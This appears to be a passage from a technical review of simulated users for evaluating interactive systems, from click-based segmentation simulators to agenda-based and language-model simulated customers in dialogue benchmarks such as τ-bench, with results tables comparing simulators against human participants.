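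On MRI scans, the entry's final Dice score was 0.80 with a real box and 0.15 without one. Part of the drop may be because objects without a box are harder, but not all of it. nnInteractive, the model the entry started from, averaged 0.73 over all the MRI cases, more than half of which had no box. Even if it scored perfectly on the rest, it must have averaged about 0.5 on those without a box. The entry's weakness here was its dependence on the box rather than on the click rule, but the cause was similar in that the developers had built it around the inputs they expected.

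### Models that learn to click

Some recent systems perform the user's role themselves. In *SegAgent*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two multimodal language models, which accept images and text, to behave like annotators. Each model receives a photograph with the current mask shown in green and a description of the object, then outputs the coordinates of the next click. An ordinary click-based network then updates the mask.

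A program generated the "human-like annotation trajectories" used for training, because Zhu and colleagues considered it too expensive to record annotators. It derived the clicks from reference masks using the greatest-distance variant of the centre rule. The researchers then removed clicks that barely improved the mask. This kept the model from learning to fit small errors in the reference masks, but made the sequences less human, since real annotators make some clicks that achieve nothing.

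Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the sequences are close to optimal and lack diversity. To improve on them, they ran the trained model on the training images. They kept each click that raised the overlap and replaced each one that lowered it with the rule's choice, so the model learned from its own attempts but was still corrected by the rule. This raised the IoU from 71 to 87 points on a set of thin objects, such as insect legs and bicycle spokes.

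The results do show that a model can learn to find and fix errors visually, because it has no reference mask for a new photograph and so can't simply apply the rule. But the results show very little about human annotators. If the model tends to click in the middle of an error, it learned to do so from the clicks in its training examples. It also chooses each click from the current mask, with no record of its earlier clicks, so it can't learn to try somewhere else after a click that changed nothing.

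The model sometimes clicks just outside the edge of a thin object because it fails to write precise coordinates. A person might also miss the edge, but there is no reason to expect the model to miss where a person's hand would slip. Zhu and colleagues score only the finished masks, and a good mask can come from clicks that no person would make. To find out whether such a model clicks like an annotator, a researcher would have to compare its clicks with recorded human ones, as Antonov and colleagues did with their clickability model.

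TriSegAgent, Hu and colleagues' agent for 3D scans, avoids imitation by using general-purpose models that were not specifically trained to click. The model draws a rough box around an error. Ordinary code then proposes up to five points inside the box, all on the correct side of the current mask's boundary, and the model picks one. If the model rejects the new mask, the program undoes the click. On a subset of 190 targets, the mean Dice was 0.66 with this method and 0.61 when the model wrote the coordinates itself.

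Because the agent judges masks by eye, it can accept a wrong one, which a robot user with the reference mask can't do. It did so on 12 of the 190 targets. This makes it a more realistic stand-in for a person in one respect. But its careful aim comes partly from the code, and nobody yet knows whether doctors would accept the same wrong masks.

### The cross-test table

Developers can check any simulated user with the kind of grid that Amrehn and colleagues filled in. They train one system on each simulator and then test every system on every simulator. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) traces the idea in dialogue systems research to a 2005 proposal by Schatzmann and colleagues.

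In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) tested systems with people as well as simulators. They built six simulated customers for a restaurant service, three that followed handwritten rules and three that had learned their behaviour from recorded conversations. They then trained one system on each simulator. First, 100 people tried each system and reported whether it had solved their problem, with half a point for a partial solution. Shi and colleagues then ran the cross-test to see whether each system's success carried over to the other simulators.

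| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Average success with the other five | Solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, template sentences | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Rules, sentences from real dialogues | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Rules, generated sentences | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Learned, template sentences | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Learned, sentences from real dialogues | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
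| Learned as a whole | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Success with the training simulator was a poor predictor of success with people. The rankings in those two columns have a Kendall's τ of −0.20, whereas ranking the systems by their average over the other five simulators gives a τ of 0.73 with the human ranking. The difference is large, although six systems are too few for a precise estimate and some of the human scores are too close to separate.

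Some simulators are easier than others, so it is fairer to compare the systems in such a table on the same test simulator. *GenTUS* (2022) compared a system trained on a neural simulator with one trained on a simpler, rule-based simulator. On the neural simulator, the neural-trained system succeeded in 53% of dialogues and the rule-trained system in 50%. On the rule-based simulator, they succeeded in 68% and 78%. The neural-trained system's higher score on the rule-based simulator doesn't show that it failed to adapt to its training simulator, because both systems did better on the rule-based one.

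Several simulators that are variants of one design can dominate the average, as the 18 configurations of one rule did in the liver experiment. Averaging within each design first would prevent this.

Even a fair table can't establish that a simulator is realistic. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* suggests that if a system does well with every simulator, the one that trained it is probably diverse and realistic. The liver experiment supports only the claim about diversity. The network in second place had trained on seeds at random positions, a tenth of them with the wrong label. No doctor works that way, so varied training can make a system robust even when the simulator doesn't behave like a real user.

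The remedy is to add a test with real people to the table. For click-based segmentation, at least the first round needn't be expensive, because a developer could run each trained network on the first clicks that Antonov and colleagues have already collected.

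## Simulated users in conversation

In a conversation, a simulated user has to choose what to say and then put it into words. Early simulators used rules to make the choice. Today a language model usually does both, so simulated users sound much more like people, but their behaviour is harder to check.

### A goal and a stack of things to say

Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues introduced the most common rule-based design in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007). They wanted to train a spoken tourist information service, but they had no recorded conversations to learn from because nobody had used it yet.

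Their simulated caller has a goal and an agenda. The goal contains constraints, such as "a cheap bar in the centre", and requests for information, such as the bar's phone number. The agenda is a stack of things the caller still has to say, with the most urgent on top. At the start, the program turns each constraint into a statement and each request into a question, and puts "goodbye" at the bottom. Each round then has three steps:

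1. The program takes the top n items off the agenda, and these become the caller's turn.
2. The system replies. The program fills in any requests that the reply answers and may change a constraint, for instance if nothing matches it.
3. For each item in the reply, the program pushes a response onto the agenda. It then deletes duplicates and questions that the system has already answered.

In an invented example, a caller wants to book a table for four at an Italian restaurant in the centre at 7 pm and get a reference number.

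| Turn | What the system has just done | Agenda, from the top | Items used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greeted the caller | Italian; centre; 4 people; 7 pm; ask for reference; goodbye | 2 |
| 2 | Confirmed "Indian" and asked how many people | Correct to Italian; 4 people; 7 pm; ask for reference; goodbye | 1 |
| 3 | Suggested an Italian restaurant in the centre and asked for the number of people and the time | 4 people; 7 pm; ask for reference; goodbye | 2 |
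| 4 | Offered 8 pm because 7 pm is full, and given a reference number | Accept; goodbye | 2 |

Before turn 2, the system mishears "Italian" as "Indian". This conflicts with the goal, so the program pushes a correction to the top. It also pushes "4 people" in response to the question about the number of people, and deletes the older copy further down. Before turn 4, the program changes the time in the goal to 8 pm, pushes an acceptance, and deletes the question about the reference number.

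The number n represents how much initiative the caller takes. With n = 4 in the first turn, the caller would have given all the details at once. Schatzmann and colleagues draw n at random, mostly from small values. The responses can be random too:

P(new items | reply, goal) = Π P(new item i | reply item i, goal)

For example, a simulated caller who hears "Indian" might say "no" half the time and "Italian" the other half, so *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* objects to calling the design rule-based and describes it as a probabilistic framework. In the original version, the researchers set the probabilities by hand. *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, by Keizer, Gasic and colleagues, later estimated them from the behaviour of real users.

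Schatzmann and colleagues trained their service on simulated calls, and its performance levelled off after about 25,000 of them. They then had 40 people make 160 calls. The service recommended a suitable venue in 145 of these (90.6%), even though it misrecognised about 30% of the words. This shows that a handmade simulator can train a useful system, but the study didn't compare the simulated callers' behaviour with that of the 40 people.

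### Simulators that convince readers

People's ratings of simulated conversations can be a misleading guide to a simulator's quality. Shi and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate conversations from each of their six restaurant simulators, described in the previous section. The highest overall rating, 4.74, went to a simulator that had learned what to say from recorded conversations and said it in template sentences, but the system trained on it ranked fifth of the six when people used it. The system that ranked first was trained on an agenda-based simulator that borrowed sentences from real conversations and was rated only 3.74. Apart from one simulator that did worst on both measures, the two rankings are almost exactly reversed.

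Shi and colleagues attribute the problem to the learned simulators, which mostly followed the most common paths through the recorded conversations and seldom asked whether there was another option. The agenda-based simulators had an explicit rule for asking this, so systems trained on them had more practice at answering it. A volunteer reading one conversation at a time would have no reason to notice that the question was missing.

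Testing on a single simulator can also mislead, even if the system wasn't trained on it. When tested on another learned simulator, the system trained on the top-rated simulator succeeded in 97.5% of conversations, compared with 96.5% for one trained on an agenda-based simulator, although people found the agenda-trained system clearly better. When tested on one of the agenda-based simulators, the system trained on the top-rated simulator succeeded in only 30.5% of conversations.

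### Why language models replaced the rules

Agenda rules are hard to write. Shi and colleagues found many special cases even in restaurant booking, and consider it impractical to write rules for a task like negotiation. Template sentences are also repetitive. Shi and colleagues' agenda-based simulator with templates used only 180 different words. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) moved towards the current approach by using an agenda to choose what to say and a neural network to turn it into a sentence.

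A large language model can simulate a user without an agenda or templates. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, the model playing the customer receives a short written description of the customer's identity and goal. It then chats with the agent, which can look up and change orders or flight bookings in a database. This method also works for topics that nobody has reduced to a list of slots, and the wording can vary between conversations.

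A language-model simulator's behaviour is harder to inspect and repeat than an agenda-based simulator's. If an agenda-based caller says something odd, a developer can print the agenda and find the rule responsible, but a language model has no such list. A tester who saves an agenda simulator's code and random seed can also run the same caller again years later, whereas a company can withdraw its language model at any time. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but Anthropic had already retired it.

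Changing the model that simulates the user can change an agent's measured success rate. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same GPT-4o-based agent on τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks with four models playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They caution that the tasks may have been in Sonnet 4.5's training data.

Some developers have brought the agenda back. In *ARGUS* (2026), one language model uses a fixed set of commands to update an explicit stack of tasks and may not write dialogue. A second step turns the updated stack into a message. A tester can once again read the stack, although a language model still decides how to change it.

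### Replacing the simulated customer with people

Two studies from 2026 ran τ-bench tasks with people playing the customer. In the larger, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 451 people had 495 conversations with an agent based on GPT-5.2, three for each of the 165 tasks. The best of the study's 31 simulators scored 76.0 for likeness to people, compared with 92.7 for people themselves. Many of the simulators inflated the agent's success rate.

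One pair of conversations shows how a simulated customer can make the agent's job easier. In both, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if they had it, the order number. The human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered every part in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

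Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's when it simulated a user. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. When something went wrong, simulated customers tended to suggest an alternative politely, whereas a person might complain. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call these differences an "easy mode" for the agent.

The overall score of 76.0 is harder to interpret because it averages six quite different measures. The table compares DeepSeek-V3.1, the top-ranked simulator, with the groups of people.

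| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 42.3 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 11.3 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 13.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 5.9 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 3.8 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 23.1 |

About two-fifths of the gap comes from communication style, including politeness, message length and how often messages contain a dash. Very little comes from the agent's success rates. A tester who only wants to know how often the agent succeeds at tasks of a given difficulty could therefore get much more accurate results than the overall gap suggests, with the right simulator. With GPT-5.1 as the simulated customer, the error in success rates was about twice as large as between groups of people.

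The human conversations are also an imperfect standard. A language model removed those in which the participant had played the role badly. This was sensible, but it probably removed some of the carelessness and confusion that real customers show.

### Which customers does the simulator resemble?

Seshadri and colleagues asked whether simulated customers represent some groups of people better than others. They chose 18 shopping tasks and recruited people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups. Each person did four tasks with the GPT-4o agent.

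The agent succeeded on 45.2% of tasks with the American participants, about 5 points below its overall success rate with a simulated customer on the same 18 tasks. The researchers had picked these tasks so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer was spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes the average 50%. The higher rates of 67.0% to 75.9% with simulated customers come from all 115 tasks, so they are not directly comparable.

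The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated figure, but 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would miss this gap. Differences between young adults in the four countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

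Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation makes hard tasks look harder than they are. On tasks where the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some of this difference comes from how they selected the tasks. An agent that completes a task one time in five will still fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the "0%" group were probably not impossible for it. Task selection can't as easily explain why the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, though there were only three tasks at each level.

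The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the human failures, because people misunderstood or only partly followed their instructions. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it handle confused customers.

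However, some of those human errors may come from the role-play. A participant instructed to return a lamp and exchange a kettle can easily forget the kettle, which is less likely for a customer with a broken kettle at home. Both studies used people acting out somebody else's request, so neither directly shows how well the agent would do with people who have problems of their own.

How forthcoming a simulated person is also matters when researchers want to measure what people contribute. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that work alone with agents that work with a simulated human collaborator, whose behaviour depends on a persona chosen by the tester. In one airline task, the agent working alone booked the wrong cabin, while the agent that could ask a question booked the right one. Working as equal partners raised task scores by up to 36.7 points. With an effect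 that large, a different simulated collaborator would probably still raise scores. The size of the gain is less certain, because the benefit of asking a question depends on how good the answer is, and Wu and colleagues found that the gains depend partly on who gives the input.

### Can a simulated user also judge the agent?

In some tests, a language model both talks to the agent and rates it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with those of the people who had taken part in the conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for how human it seemed and by 18% for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

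τ-bench itself doesn't use ratings. A program checks whether the database ends up in the expected state and, in the original rules, whether the agent's messages contain the required information. People's opinions had little to do with this check. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were also nearly the same for conversations that passed and failed.

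Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the check misses what users care about. This is true of qualities like smoothness, but participants can be wrong about task success because a customer can't see the database. If the agent says it sent a refund to a gift card but sent it to a credit card, the customer will leave satisfied and the check will correctly record a failure. The check can also be wrong, since later audits found errors in some of the tasks and their expected results. A tester therefore needs to measure both what the agent did and what the customer thought of it.

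### Giving the simulator a profile

The simplest remedy for a simulated user that is too polite and wordy is to describe a more realistic user in the language model's instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Politeness fell from 44% of turns to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language became rarer. The overall score for likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

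Profiles of individual users have worked better. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine AI assistants for help with a maths problem or a piece of writing. For each conversation, a language model wrote a profile of the person, covering traits such as message length, how they gave feedback and what they already knew. GPT-4o then played that person in a conversation with the same kind of assistant, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistant.

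Dou and colleagues compared these ratings with those of the original users. They averaged both sets for each assistant at each of three difficulty levels in maths, and for each of three document types in writing, which gave 27 pairs of averages per task.

| | Maths tutoring | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings, without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
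| Correlation when GPT-4o rated the real conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Words per message, without a profile | 89.5 | 123.9 |
| Words per message, with the best profile | 23.5 | 58.2 |
| Words per message, people | 15.5 | 32.6 |

The third row shows the best result that could be expected from a simulated user with this rater. With the profile, the simulator comes close to that limit in maths tutoring but remains far from it in writing. The simulated conversations cost about 10 cents each, compared with $5 to $7 for a real one.

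The profiles come from the same conversations that the simulator is supposed to predict, so they give it information it wouldn't have in ordinary use. If a weak assistant annoys a patient person into sending curt complaints, the profile may describe that person as curt and critical. When the simulated person then complains about the same assistant, the ratings will agree, but only because the profile already reflected the real person's reaction. To rule this out, a tester could build each profile from one conversation and use it to predict another by the same person.

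The correlation is also between averages. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 55.9% of cases. A simulator can therefore be useful for comparing assistants even if it cannot predict how a particular person will feel.

### Planting faults in a simulator

A high score for realism is reassuring only if a bad simulator would have scored lower. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether published methods for evaluating simulators gave lower scores to simulators they had deliberately damaged. Their simulated users started from records of real sessions and worked with agents to make things such as web apps, games and designs. The team introduced ten faults, one at a time, such as making the user approve broken work, changing the user's goal,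 or making the user favour a particular agent.

| Evaluation method | Faults detected, out of ten |
|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 6 |
| SWE-Together | 6 |
| VISTA | 5 |
| Mind the Sim2Real Gap | 0 |
| Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own method | 10 |

None of the four older methods detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. One of the faults was the profile problem described above, in which annoyance with one assistant becomes a permanent trait. SimulatorArena's measures detected a change in the messages, but its measure of how agents rank did not reliably fall.

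The last two rows of the table need some caution. The zero is only for the behaviour index, one part of the method in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues had designed for customer service chats. The perfect score is for the new method, whose own team chose the faults, and a method counted as successful if any one of its measures fell reliably. The new method could also fail to separate good simulators from bad ones. When the fault was ending sessions too early, its measures of typical behaviour rose, because the undamaged simulator talked for longer than real users do and shorter sessions looked more realistic.

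The undamaged simulators had some of the same faults. In one session, a user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered two image files and another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". In another session, a real user had complained that a program was "not updating", but the simulated user named the faulty line of code and explained how to fix it. That simulator put code in its messages about three and a half times as often as people did.

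The team then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. They measured how well each simulator ranked nine agents, how closely its overall behaviour matched real users', and how faithfully it kept to each user's goal, requirements and manner.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Overall behaviour | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | **87** | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | **57** | 79 | 74 |
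| Profile with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | **84** |
| Profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator was best on all three measures. SimulatorArena's simulator ranked the agents most accurately, putting about 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order. Sonnet 5 got 26 right but did better on both measures of behaviour. With only nine agents, a difference of four pairs could be chance, but the result does not support the idea that the most lifelike simulator also ranks agents most accurately.

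### Training a model to be a user

Language models trained to be helpful assistants make unrealistic users because they tend to keep helping. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the simulated user asked a question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to supply the answer in about 60% of cases. It also almost never ended a conversation at the point where a real user had.

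They therefore trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of the conversation. They took 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT and had another model summarise what each user wanted. UserLM-8b learned to use that summary and the conversation so far to predict the user's next message and when the user would leave.

They measured its success by perplexity, which is closely related to the likelihood score L for clicks and eye movements:

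perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(word i | everything before it) )

Here N is the number of words or parts of words in the real users' messages. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely options. On conversations from a separate collection, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an assistant model of the same size. Starting from a model not yet trained as an assistant gave better results than retraining one that had been.

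When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, GPT-4o's score as the assistant on a set of maths and coding tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues see the lower score as a more realistic estimate. But no people did these tasks, so it is unknown which score is closer to what GPT-4o would achieve with real users. UserLM-8b may also have caused some of the failures. It passed on about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added its own demands, such as a rule against using certain built-in functions.

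*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* did include a human baseline, and UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 for likeness to people. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Three other models trained for role-play or human-like behaviour also did worse than the best general-purpose models. When any of the four played the user, the agent succeeded less often than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in following complicated instructions. All four models are small, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that training a larger model this way would fail.

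Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants made worse simulated users, mainly by comparing larger and smaller versions of the same models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, which covered 31 models, found more mixed results. Among OpenAI's GPT models, the more capable ones tended to be more like people, but other families showed no reliable trend.

A developer could also train a simulator by rewarding it whenever a judge mistakes its messages for a person's. SimulatorArena's evaluation includes a language model that classifies users as real or simulated, and two measures of how similar their messages are. In the tests with planted faults, none of the three detected a changed goal or dropped essential requirements. This suggests that a simulator trained to satisfy such a judge would learn to write like a person but would have little incentive to pursue that person's goal. The reward would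 need to cover the user's goal and decisions as well as the wording.

### Conversations have no error map

In segmentation, a robot user has a map of every error and only needs to choose a point on it. An agenda-based simulator similarly finds errors by comparing the system's reply with the caller's goal. If the caller wants Italian food and the system offers Indian, the mismatch is clear. This works only because the whole task fits into a few named slots, such as the type of food.

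A user who wants a better opening paragraph for a letter has no list of what to fix. The draft may be too formal, too long, or fine apart from one word, and the user may not know what is wrong until they see another version. Even in τ-bench, where a correct final database exists, comparing it with the current one shows what the agent still has to do, but not whether a customer would notice that something was missing or how they would bring it up.

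A recording of a real user can't replace a live one, because the user's recorded responses no longer fit once a new agent does something different from the original agent. The simulators that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested therefore have to keep the person's aims and apply them to work the person never saw.

Realism is harder to define for messages than for clicks. Two clicks at the same point are the same input to any system that accepts clicks, but messages can ask for the same thing without sharing any words, or for different things while sharing most of them. Some differences also matter more than others. An agent will probably respond the same way whether or not a message contains a dash, but a missing order number can add several turns to the conversation.

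Conversation also makes realism harder to measure. A tester can calculate the distance between two clicks, but has to use an indirect measure for messages. Zhou, Sun and colleagues count words and phrases from fixed lists, so "I'd like the red one instead" could count as a change of strategy after an error, even if the agent had made none. A language model can judge the meaning, but may share the simulator's blind spots, especially if both are the same model. Fluent sentences can win over human readers, as they did Shi and colleagues' volunteers.

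The opening message is the easiest part of a conversation to compare between simulated and real users, as the first click is in segmentation. Training the simulator on real users clearly helps with this message. On a measure of how much the wording varies between openings, UserLM-8b, which was trained this way, scored 94.6, compared with 94.0 for real users and 74.4 for GPT-4o. A tester usually learns more from what happens after the system makes a mistake, but that part of the conversation is harder to compare.
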